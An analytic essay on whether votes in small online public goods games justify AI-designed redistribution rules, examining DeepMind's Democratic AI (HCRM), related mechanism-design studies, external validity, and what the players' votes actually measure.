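# Whether small online economic games can justify AI-designed institutions

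## The claim and what external validity means

Some AI researchers use small economic games to look for social rules that people would accept. They reason that if players vote for a rule that an AI system designed, their votes are evidence that the rule fits what society wants. The leading example is Democratic AI, a method from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to share out money among the four players of an online game, and a majority of players preferred its rule to the competing rules. When they announced the result, Koster and colleagues presented it as an answer to the problem of building AI systems "that align with human values".

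AI researchers call this problem value alignment, and it is hard partly because people disagree about values. Economists and political scientists argue about which policies are fair or efficient, so a researcher who builds one view of fairness into a system takes a side. To avoid this, the researcher can tell the system to win as many votes as it can and let the players decide what makes a rule good. A game suits this purpose because the players vote with real money at stake, and a laboratory can repeat it with thousands of people.

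The researcher still makes some of the choices. In *Deep mechanism design*, a later review from much of the same group, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that somebody has to decide whose votes to collect and how to add them up. Koster and colleagues describe Democratic AI as a research method, not a recipe for running public policy, and the 2025 review places such work largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Its inventors do not claim that votes in a game justify an institution, but they do suggest that the votes carry some weight outside the game, which needs a separate argument.

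### The public goods game

This work is based on a version of the public goods game, which economists have used for decades to study cooperation. In the standard form, each player receives some money, called the endowment, decides how much of it to pay into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each paid in.

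In one round, for example, four players might have 10 coins each, with a multiplier of 1.6. If all four pay in everything, the fund holds 40 coins, grows to 64 and gives each player 16. If nobody pays in anything, each player keeps 10, so the group does better by cooperating. But if one player keeps all 10 coins while the other three pay in all of theirs, the fund holds 30 coins, grows to 48 and gives each player 12. The three contributors end the round with 12 coins each, and the free rider ends it with 22.

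| Players who pay in all 10 coins | Fund after multiplication | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

A player who keeps the 10 coins instead of paying them in earns 6 coins more, whatever the others do (22 instead of 16, 18 instead of 12, and so on down the table). This is because each coin paid into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which each of the four players receives 0.4. The player who pays it in therefore loses 0.6 coins, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. A player with endowment *e* who contributes *c* earns *e* − *c* + 0.4*C*, where *C* is the sum of all four contributions.

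Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the multiplier divided by the number of players, here 1.6 divided by 4. When this return is below 1 and the multiplier is above 1, the game is a social dilemma, because each person earns more by not contributing, but all earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

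Koster and colleagues kept the four players and the multiplier of 1.6, but they varied the sharing rule and, in many groups, gave one player a larger endowment than the rest. The sharing rule sets the incentives. For example, if the fund paid each player back 1.6 coins for every coin they put in, contributing would be the selfish choice and the dilemma would disappear.

Under equal sharing, people typically start by contributing around half of what they have, even though each would earn more by contributing nothing, and then contribute less and less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran the game at a Swiss university with 616 participants, in groups of four and with the same multiplier of 1.6. In groups whose members saw only their own earnings after each round, contributions fell from 49% of the endowment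 to 18% over nine rounds. For comparison, the paper cites an average fall of 2.4 percentage points a round across 237 games.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute it to conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Many of them want to give slightly less than the others, so contributions fall from round to round even though most players are not selfish. Burton-Chellew and Guérin think instead that most players are self-interested but confused, and that contributions fall as they learn that contributing lowers their earnings. To test the two explanations, they separated two kinds of feedback that experimenters normally give together. Contributions fell by 3.6 points a round among players who saw only their own earnings, and by 1.9 points among players who saw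 only what the others had contributed. Before the main game, 82% of participants contributed even when the other three players were computers and no one else could benefit.

Preferences may also change during play. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had 134 students play a related two-person game for ten rounds and asked them in each round how they would respond to every possible move by their partner. Of the 54 who began by matching their partner's move exactly, only 16 still favoured that strategy in the last five rounds. A large share of the conditional cooperators became unconditional free riders, and almost no free riders became conditional cooperators.

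This dispute bears on the claim about votes. To the extent that players are still learning the game as they play, their choices reflect that learning, and their votes may too. In that case, players have less of a settled preference that could guide the design of an institution outside the game.

### The four dimensions of external validity

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Internal validity is the degree to which the study correctly identified the cause of what happened to its own participants. A study can identify that cause correctly even if its result hardly applies outside the experiment.

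Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, put the idea into a form that researchers can check. An experiment estimates an average effect, the mean difference between what happens to its participants with a treatment and what would happen without it:

E[*Y*(*T* = 1, *c*) − *Y*(*T* = 0, *c*)], averaged over the population *P* in the study.

Here *T* is the treatment, *Y* the outcome and *c* the context. The researcher or policy maker names a target, which has its own population *P*\*, treatment *T*\*, outcome *Y*\* and context *c*\*. The result is externally valid if the same calculation with the starred quantities would lead to the same conclusion. No experiment is valid for every target, so we can judge whether a result generalises only after someone has specified the target.

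Suppose the target is one country's system of taxes and benefits. The populations differ, since the players are people who do paid tasks online and the target includes every resident. The treatment in the game is a formula for dividing one fund, which is much smaller in scope than a tax code with its collectors and exemptions. The outcome is a vote on which rule to play under for a few more rounds, whereas a country needs consent that lasts for years. The context also differs, since the players are anonymous strangers with no shared history or courts.

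Statisticians have the most practice with the first of these differences. If a study has too few old people and age affects how people respond to the treatment, the analyst can give the older participants more weight. This correction works as long as no unmeasured trait affects both who joins the study and how strongly the treatment works on them. Differences in context are harder to correct for, because everyone in the study shares the same context. Egami and Hartman give the example of a campaign to raise turnout in an electorally safe district. The data contain nothing about competitive districts, however many voters take part. Experiments on groups of four have the same problem when their results are applied to a group of four million.

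*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) makes the limit precise for experiments at several sites, where features of the site change the effect. Experiments at *S* sites yield at most *S* − 1 independent comparisons between sites. In the paper's main application, microcredit experiments in six countries give at most five comparisons, but a prediction for another country, Bosnia and Herzegovina, involves nine terms that describe the lending environment. Even if the terms simply add up, at least four combinations of them remain unknown. Adding borrowers in the six countries would make each country's estimate more precise but would not reduce the number of unknown combinations.

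A smaller example of theirs shows why. Two features matter, and experiments exist at one site with neither feature and at another with both, where the effect is larger by 1.2. The data don't determine how much of that 1.2 comes from each feature, so the first feature alone could add any amount, positive or negative. If an analyst assumes that neither feature can shift the effect by more than 1, the first must add between 0.2 and 1. A single game with one format and one kind of player corresponds to a single site, so it provides no comparisons between sites.

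### Direction, size and whole institutions

How much this matters depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that the direction of an effect carries over, so a rule that raises contributions in the game also raises them elsewhere. A stronger claim is that the size carries over, so a 10% rise in the game means a rise of about 10% outside it. The strongest is that a whole institution carries over, so the rule, together with the people who run it and live under it, would work in a society and deserve the support it won in the game.

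Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory experiments in economics are meant to find the direction of an effect, not its size. An economist who finds that one auction format earns more than another in the laboratory does not expect the same gap in the next real sale. Even the economists who ran experiments to test designs for the US government's radio spectrum auctions were looking for general principles of bidding and did not try to predict magnitudes.

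They take the formal version of their argument from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman. Suppose an outcome depends on the factor under study and on other factors. The size of the factor's effect carries over from the laboratory only if the effect is the same at every level of the factor and doesn't depend on the other factors. The direction carries over if the outcome keeps moving one way as the factor rises and no change in the other factors reverses that movement. Because a laboratory always simplifies, it always changes the other factors, so the condition for direction is much easier to meet.

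Critics of laboratory economics accept this much, including John List, who with Steven Levitt began a long dispute over whether behavior in the laboratory predicts behavior elsewhere. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, consider the laboratory especially well suited to finding the direction of an effect and poorly suited to estimating its size precisely. They add that an ordinary experiment measures the effect only for people who agree to take part.

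The direction of an effect does sometimes reverse outside the laboratory, however. Kessler and Vesterlund discuss all-pay charity auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. Theory and laboratory experiments agreed that such auctions raise more money than other methods, but field studies found that they raised less. The experiments were designed on the assumption that everyone would bid, whereas in the field many potential donors stayed away. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the failure to the model behind the experiments rather than to the laboratory method. That is fair, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to adopt a rule, because the missing factor was discovered only in the field. The public goods game has a similar gap, since a player who dislikes the sharing rule can stop contributing but cannot take the endowment to another group.

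Changing the rules of a game can reverse the direction of an effect. Alsobay and colleagues ran public goods games under 360 conditions with 7,100 online participants, and compared games that differed only in whether players could pay to fine one another. They scored group earnings from 0 for no cooperation to 1 for full cooperation. In the confirmatory part of the study, allowing fines lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Recruitment and screens were the same throughout, so the difference between the settings came from the rules.

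Even a claim about direction therefore needs evidence from a range of settings. Egami and Hartman recommend that researchers deliberately vary people, treatments, outcomes and contexts and check whether the effect keeps the same sign. If it does, the sign also holds for the target, provided that the target's effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the experiments. The difficulty for a national institution is that nobody knows whether its effect lies within the range that small games produce.

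Designing an institution also requires knowing the size of a rule's effect, because rules have costs. In the game above, a rule that leads each of the four players to pay in one more coin creates 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 extra coins a round. The group gains if the rule costs 2 coins a round to run, but loses if it costs 3. Someone who knows only that contributions go up cannot tell whether the group gains or loses. Size also matters when a rule takes from richer players to pay poorer ones, because the richer ones will put up with only so much before they stop contributing. Institutions also have parts that the game lacks, such as officials and a way to appeal against them, and the game cannot show even the direction of these parts' effects.

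A vote in a four-person game can support a working institution only if all of these conditions hold. The AI system must have learned a rule that works with real people, not only with the simulated players it trained with. Voters must be judging the rule itself, not just the coins they received under it. They must resemble the people who would live under the rule, and if it is to apply in other societies, people there must share their ideas of cooperation and fairness. The rule must still work when people can punish one another, including those who cooperate. It must also work in much larger groups and under different rules of play. People's behavior in the game must match their behavior outside it to some useful degree. Institutions first tested in the laboratory must have a record of working once built. Finally, a majority's preference, alone or with specific safeguards, must be enough to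 give the institution legitimate authority over the people who voted against it.

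## How an AI system learned a sharing rule from four-player games

In Democratic AI, researchers record people playing the public goods game and train neural networks to imitate them. An AI system then searches for the sharing rule that wins the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers try that rule on new people, add the new records to the old ones, and repeat the process. Koster and colleagues used this method to arrive at a rule they call the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. A redistribution mechanism is any rule that sets how much of the common fund each player receives.

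Each group had a head player, who received 10 coins every round, and three tail players, who each received the same fixed amount every round, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. The researchers studied how people behave under existing rules before using an AI system to design a new one.

### Three ways to divide the fund

The researchers began with three rules that correspond to positions in political philosophy. Under the strict egalitarian rule, each player receives a quarter of the fund, as in the standard game. Under the libertarian rule, each player receives 1.6 coins for every coin they paid in, so no money passes between players. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for what they started with.

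All three belong to one family of rules with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*. For a given player, let *c* be the contribution, *e* the endowment and *ρ* = *c*/*e* the fraction contributed. Let *c̄* and *ρ̄* be the averages of *c* and *ρ* among the other three players, and *C* and *P* the sums over all four. The player's payout is

*y* = *vF* + (1 − *v*)*A*, where

*A* = 1.6 × [*wc* + (1 − *w*)*c̄*] and

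*F* = 1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × [*wρ* + (1 − *w*)*ρ̄*].

The number *w* sets how much the payout depends on the player's own contribution, and *v* sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. When *w* = 1/4, both *A* and *F* equal a quarter of the fund, so the rule is strict egalitarian whatever the value of *v*.

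Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the head player pays in 5 and each tail player pays in all 4. The contributions add up to 17 coins and the fund grows to 27.2. The players have contributed fractions of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, which sum to 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the head player receives 0.5/3.5, or one seventh, of the fund.

| Rule | Head player receives | Head player ends with | Each tail player receives and ends with |
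|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends the round with less than the original 10 coins. Contributing more doesn't prevent the loss, since even if the head player pays in all 10 coins, the fund grows to 35.2 and each player receives only 8.8. As long as the tail players pay in everything, the head player does best by paying in nothing, because any contribution loses money. The fund would then shrink to 19.2 coins, and each tail player would receive 6.4 instead of 7.8.

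People behaved roughly as expected from these sums. In a first experiment with 756 participants, contributions fell from round to round under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule with unequal endowments, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. The head player also gave less when the others were poorer. The researchers did not vary the order of the rules in this experiment, but they found almost the same pattern in a later experiment that did.

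A designer who wants votes therefore faces a trade-off. Three of the four voters are tail players, who gain when a rule moves money from the head player to them. But the head player often holds the largest part of the group's money, and a rule that takes too much of it leaves little to share.

### Training on imitated players

The AI system's training took about 10 million games, too many to play with people, so it played with virtual players, which are neural networks trained to imitate how people play and vote. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the published paper, reports that the virtual players were based on records of 4,809 ten-round games from pilot experiments under various rules, including earlier versions of HCRM. At least one player had dropped out in nearly half of these games. The records included 326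 games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, but none in which the three poorer players received 6 or 8 coins each, two conditions in which the researchers later tested the rule.

Each virtual player is a network that stands for one person. After every round it receives the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players, and it produces a probability for each possible next contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The network has a memory, so its predictions can depend on the whole game so far. During training, the researchers adjusted it until its predictions came close to what the recorded person did next, and they checked it against the play of 384 people whose games were not used in training.

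Voting needed a separate model. In the pilot experiments, the best predictor of a person's vote was the relative payout, meaning the payout divided by the endowment. The researchers therefore had each virtual player vote for rule A over rule B with probability

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.4 × (*a* − *b*)]),

where *a* and *b* are the player's relative payouts under the two rules, summed over ten rounds. A tail player with an endowment of 4 who receives 4 more coins in total under rule A votes for it with a probability of 80%. For a head player with an endowment of 10, the same 4 coins give a probability of only 64%. The formula contains nothing about fairness, what the other players receive or the coins that a player kept.

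The rule is another neural network. In each round it takes in the four endowments, contributions and fractions, and outputs four shares that add up to 1. Koster and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards those that score higher. The score here was the number of votes. In each of 10,000 training steps, virtual players played 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under a fixed rival, then cast 2,048 votes between the two. The whole training used about 20 million votes.

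The researchers chose HCRM's rival by holding a tournament among rules from the family above, with virtual players as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so they optimised HCRM to beat it among simulated voters who care about relative payouts.

### What HCRM does

Koster and colleagues gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, so they could plot its whole behaviour as a surface showing how the head player's share depends on what the head and tail players contribute. The rule is broadly liberal egalitarian, since payouts follow the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. But HCRM pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. The head player in the example above, who contributed 5 of 10 coins, is close to that threshold.

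HCRM pays out the whole fund every round, so whatever it withholds from a low contributor goes to the others. This gives players a reason to contribute a larger fraction of their endowment than the rest of the group. Tacchetti and colleagues say that when all endowments are equal, HCRM rewards contributions even more strongly than the libertarian rule does. They suspect this helps players, who know nothing about the rule in advance, learn sooner that contributing pays.

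Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that penalise free riders. The training gives only indirect support for this, because the virtual voters responded only to their own payouts. The AI system learned to withhold money from low contributors because this raised payouts, and higher payouts won votes. The training cannot show whether real players liked the penalty itself or only the money that came with it, so that question has to be examined through their votes.

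### How people voted on it

The researchers tested HCRM on new groups. Each group played ten rounds under HCRM and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again. HCRM won the overall vote against every rival.

| Rival | Players | Share voting for HCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
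| Mechanism trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The published counts contain a small inconsistency. Koster and colleagues give a sample of 2,508 for the first three comparisons, but the players in those rows add up to 3,260. Their total for the first three experiments, 4,776, implies 3,284. The preprint's votes for each set of endowments also add up to 3,284. They include 1,768 votes in the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, rather than 1,744, which puts HCRM's share there at 53.8%. This doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes HCRM's margin over its strongest rival slightly smaller than published.

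HCRM won at least 56% of the votes against the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on the endowments. It received 64.5% when all players had 10 coins, 54.5% when the tail players had 6 or 8, and 47.4% when they had 2 or 4. In that last case, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two rules.

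The last figure combines two quite different results. By the counts in the preprint of Koster and colleagues, HCRM received 51.8% of the votes when the tail players had 4 coins but only 43.5% when they had 2. In the most unequal groups, then, a majority of the votes went to the older rule. Those groups had a Gini coefficient of 0.38, roughly that of present-day Russia. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything.)

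HCRM's overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule comes almost entirely from the groups with equal endowments. Without them, it received 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%. In groups with equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian rule is the same as the libertarian rule, because equal fractions of the endowments are equal numbers of coins. HCRM's big win there was therefore over a rule that returns to each player 1.6 times what he or she paid in, in groups that had no inequality to correct. In groups with richer and poorer members, where redistribution is most at issue, HCRM did about as well in the votes as a rule that philosophers had already described.

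The fourth comparison tested whether the AI system needed human data. Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism in the same way but replaced the virtual players with rational ones, which know the sharing rule exactly and adjust their contributions each round to raise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this mechanism learned to pay mostly the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group poorer than under HCRM. When endowments were equal, the two mechanisms were about even, and HCRM received 71 of 148 votes.

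The comparison shows that imitating how people contribute helped. It does not test the voting model, because the rational players and the virtual players voted by the same formula, which was drawn from human data. It also does not rule out that other simulated players, built without human data but less short-sighted than the rational players, would have done as well.

For the last comparison, 61 former players acted as referees and divided the fund themselves in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. They earned £2 for each vote they won. They were more reluctant than HCRM to give the head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players less for contributing a large share of their small endowments. The researchers delayed HCRM's decisions to match the time that people take, so its win was not due to speed. But the referees had practised on only three full games and one short one, while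 HCRM had trained on millions. Koster and colleagues reply that the referees also brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. Even so, the referees were beginners at this task, and the players never tried a rule that experts had developed over a long period.

### The imitation problem

The AI system predicts how people will play under a new rule by using virtual players trained on records of play under old rules. The more the new rule differs from the old ones, the less useful those records are. For example, games under equal sharing don't show what a head player does after paying in 4 coins and receiving almost nothing back. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the method, because the designer needs good models of people to find a good mechanism, but needs the mechanism to collect the data for good models.

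HCRM's predicted vote share among virtual players against the liberal egalitarian rule barely changed with inequality, ranging from 51.0% to 51.9% across the five sets of endowments. Among real players, the share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. The simulation correctly predicted that HCRM would win overall, but it did not predict the large win under equality or the loss in the most unequal groups.

A group can also change abruptly in ways that its past behaviour does not reveal. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people want until enough others have one. A model trained on records from before such a change would predict more of the same. Models that infer what people want and predict that they will pursue it have a different weakness. People rarely show what they would do in very unusual situations, so their aims remain partly unknown.

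The same group tried to reduce the problem by working in small steps. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) started from a random sharing rule and had groups play two games with the same rule and endowments, so the games differed only in how people behaved. The players then voted for the game they preferred. The researchers trained new virtual players on these votes and contributions, improved the rule by having it compete for votes against copies of itself, and tried the result with a new group of people. They stopped after seven rounds and 1,656 participants.

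In every round but the last, the researchers limited how far the rule could change before they collected new data, so the virtual players only had to predict play under a rule fairly close to ones people had already experienced. The method needed no rival rule during training and used about a quarter as many games as HCRM.

The data from successive rounds show people's behaviour changing with the rule. Virtual players trained only on earlier rounds predicted behaviour in later rounds less accurately. On the fourth round's data, for instance, the normalised prediction error for contributions was 23.3% for the model trained on the first two rounds and 13.8% for the model trained on the first three. Some of this gap may be due to the later models having more data to learn from, but its direction is what one would expect if people adapt to each new rule.

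The final rule resembled HCRM. It followed the liberal egalitarian pattern but gave low contributors very little, and their share shrank during training. When the tail players had 8 coins each and contributed only 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1% under the seventh. Because two different training methods led to similar rules, HCRM's threshold is probably not an accident of one training run or one choice of rival. However, both methods used the same game and players from online platforms.

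The HCMD-zero rule received 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule in a test with new participants, with p < 0.06. This p-value narrowly misses the 5% significance level researchers usually require. The new method achieved about the same result as the old one with less data and fewer assumptions, but it did not produce a clearly more popular rule.

Balaguer and colleagues also point out that the method is viable only where it is safe to collect data under unfinished policies. Governments would rarely have such conditions. The study's first participants played under a random rule for about twenty minutes, and the entire study cost about $40,000. Nobody could test seven versions of a tax system on a country in this way, starting with a random one. Citizens would also know what the data were for. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a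 mechanism may try to steer it, and that the training does not guarantee protection against this.

### Learning without human data

Another line of work avoids human records altogether. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy at the software company Salesforce in which both the taxpayers and the tax authority are AI systems that learn. Four or ten simulated workers move around a two-dimensional world, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for income. Each worker tries to maximise

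(*M*^(1 − *η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*,

where *M* is money after tax, *L* is labour and *η* is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal parts. In the main experiments the planner's goal was either a form of total welfare or the product of equality and productivity. The researchers chose these goals, and nobody voted on them.

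Because the workers learn from scratch under each tax system, the planner doesn't rely on data from an old one. According to the Lucas critique in economics, past data cannot show how people will respond to a new policy. Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids this problem by design. The method replaces uncertainty about how people will respond with an assumption that they will respond rationally.

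If the planner and workers both learn at similar speeds, the planner is always adjusting to behaviour that has already changed. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers learn without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another solution, in which simulated players adapt quickly to each policy while the planner learns slowly over many batches of players. A mechanism trained this way for the four-player redistribution game also encouraged real people to contribute.

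In a simple one-step economy, the AI Economist found the tax rates that are optimal under economic theory. In one version of the larger simulated world, with four workers, its taxes produced a 12% better balance of equality and productivity than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between years of high and low income.

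Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) also tested tax schedules with people in their preprint, *The AI Economist*. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 58 for a first set of games and 57 for a second. Groups of four played under a learned tax schedule, Saez's formula, US federal rates and no taxes. The learned schedule did better than federal rates and no taxes, but it only matched Saez's formula on the balance of equality and productivity. In the preprint's simulations, the learned schedule had beaten that formula by 16%.

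The comparison is loose because the test changed several things at once. The researchers removed trading because none of their interfaces for it was usable enough, and they divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. They also selected the schedule from several learned ones after finding that some transferred less well to people. People did things the simulated economy had not prepared the planner for, such as blocking one another's way to resources or trapping someone in a corner. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was too low.

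A rule learned without human data can therefore work reasonably well with people, but its advantage in simulation poorly predicts its advantage in practice. It can also be hard to imagine anyone adopting such a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original AI Economist set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people with lower incomes. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that the conclusions of their simulations are not meant for the real world.

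### A shared pool that can run out

Each round of the public goods game starts afresh, so a bad round does no lasting damage. Many real resources, such as fish stocks or a loan fund, shrink when people take too much. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game with a common pool that can shrink in this way. They again trained an AI system on virtual players before testing it on people.

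The pool starts with 200 units, which is also its maximum. Each round the mechanism divides some or all of it among four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. If the mechanism hands out all 200 units every round, the players can together keep about 57 per round indefinitely, because the 143 they return grows back to 200. If they keep more, the pool shrinks, and once it is empty nobody receives anything again.

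This time, the AI system was trained to maximise the total amount that players kept over the whole game, which the researchers call the surplus. Votes played no part in its training. Unlike HCRM, it also had a memory, so it could respond to a player's record over several rounds.

For comparison the researchers wrote simple rules that hand out the entire pool *R*. Each player receives

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*,

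where *c* is what the player returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned. With *w* = 1 everyone receives the same amount, which invites free riding. With *w* = 0 payouts are proportional to past returns, and a player who once returns nothing receives nothing for the rest of the game.

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four mechanisms. Under equal division the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active. Under a half-and-half mixture (*w* = 0.5), 30% did. Under proportional division 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players active, and often one player was left with the whole pool. Under the AI system 65% of games lasted to the end, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. The researchers reported that the AI system's surplus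 was about 150% higher than that of the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones, and that its Gini coefficient was a little over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4.

The AI system typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers used this second pattern to build a rule they could explain to players. They kept the formula above but let *w* depend on the pool, with *w* = (*R*/200)^22. When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone receives the same amount. At 190 units *w* is 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.1, which makes the division almost proportional.

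In a second experiment, again with 40 groups for each mechanism, the simple rule and the AI system did equally well on surplus, and both beat the proportional rule. The simple rule led to less inequality than the other two. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted these results, although their training data contained no games under the simple rule. This is better evidence for imitation than the votes on HCRM. However, the simple rule is fairly similar to rules in the training data, since it moves between equal and proportional division, and the data included many fixed mixtures of the two.

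So a rule that an AI system learned from simulated players can work with real ones, at least when they play the same game as in the simulation. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half of them under a retrained version of the AI system and half under the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the surplus grew under the AI system and fell under the proportional rule, so the AI system's advantage grew as players gained experience with the game.

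In the third experiment, with 80 groups for each mechanism, the retrained AI system produced a larger surplus than the simple rule but also more inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. This may be partly because players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it would treat them, while players under the AI system were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also played under only one of the two mechanisms, so nobody rated them side by side.

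## What the players' votes measure

The claim that people want HCRM rests on one answer that each player gave near the end of a 20- to 30-minute session. How much we can infer about politics from that answer depends on what the players knew and what they were trying to get when they answered.

### How the vote worked

Koster and colleagues divided each session into 34 rounds. For the first ten, the players shared the fund equally. They then learned that they would later vote on two "referees", and played ten rounds under each. They knew the referees only by a letter, a symbol and a colour. The ballot offered two choices, A or B. After voting, the players answered seven questions about the referees and then played four last rounds for money under one of them.

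A lottery decided which. Each rule's chance of being played was its share of the group's four votes, so a rule with three votes had a 75% chance. This is the same as drawing one of the four ballots at random and carrying it out. Suppose a player expects to earn *a* coins in the last four rounds under A and *b* coins under B. Voting for A instead of B changes the player's expected earnings by

(*a* − *b*)/4,

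however the other three vote. A player who prefers A therefore gains by voting for A, and has no reason to guess what the others will do. In an ordinary majority election an honest vote between two options does no harm either, but it changes the result only when the others are closely divided.

Deciding the vote by lottery instead of majority rule probably didn't change the results much. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017), students chose between two versions of a two-person game. When the computer carried out one randomly drawn ballot, 53% of 168 students chose the first version. Under majority rule, 61% of 120 did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

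The lottery protects only the vote itself from strategic behavior. A player who wanted A could, in principle, contribute more under A than under B so that the others would come to prefer A. But with four rounds at stake, few players had much reason to try. For example, if A paid one coin more per round than B, a vote for A was worth one coin.

In a vote between two rules, a player who barely prefers one counts as much as a player who strongly prefers it. HCRM was always one of the two options in the reported votes, and players could not propose a third, so a vote for HCRM may mean only that the other rule was worse. Players also had a personal stake in the result, because each knew they would keep the same endowment in the last four rounds. Those who would have chosen a different rule for a group of strangers had no way to say so.

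The players also didn't know that an AI system had designed one of the rules. Koster and colleagues accept that players who knew this might have preferred a human referee for that reason alone, and they leave the question to later studies. So the votes reflect players' preferences about payouts and don't show whether people would let an AI system set them.

### Pooled votes and three tail players

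The published vote shares pool the ballots of all groups, so HCRM's 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule could be quite different from the share of groups in which it had a majority. If every player voted for HCRM independently with a probability of 54.5%, it would win at least three of the four votes in 38% of groups, tie in 37% and lose in 25%. Players in the same group share an experience, so their votes are not really independent. Koster and colleagues allowed for this in their significance tests, but we still can't tell from the pooled percentage how often HCRM won a majority within a group.

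Whenever endowments are unequal, tail players cast three quarters of the votes. A pooled share of 54.5% could come from 60% of tail players and 38% of head players, or from 50% of tail players and 68% of head players. In the first case, the poorer players outvote the richer one, and a vote count cannot settle whether a majority may legitimately impose its preference on a minority. In the second, the poorer players are evenly split and the richer players' votes give the rule its majority. The same individual preferences could produce a different winner in a society where the better-off were a third of the voters, or where the poor voted less often.

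### What moved the votes

The votes partly show whether people like HCRM's penalty for low contributors or only the money it brings them, which HCRM's training left open. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues tried to predict each vote from the differences between the rules in the player's relative payout, the player's payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Relative payout helped predict votes in all four comparisons with other mechanisms, payout in coins in two, and total contributions in none. Models that included inequality within the group and the other players' payouts fitted less well.

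HCRM received more votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules than the payouts and contributions in the model account for, so something besides money played a part. It received no such extra votes against strict egalitarian sharing, where money explains its advantage well enough. The extra votes might have come from players who wanted to penalise free riders, but the model doesn't identify the cause.

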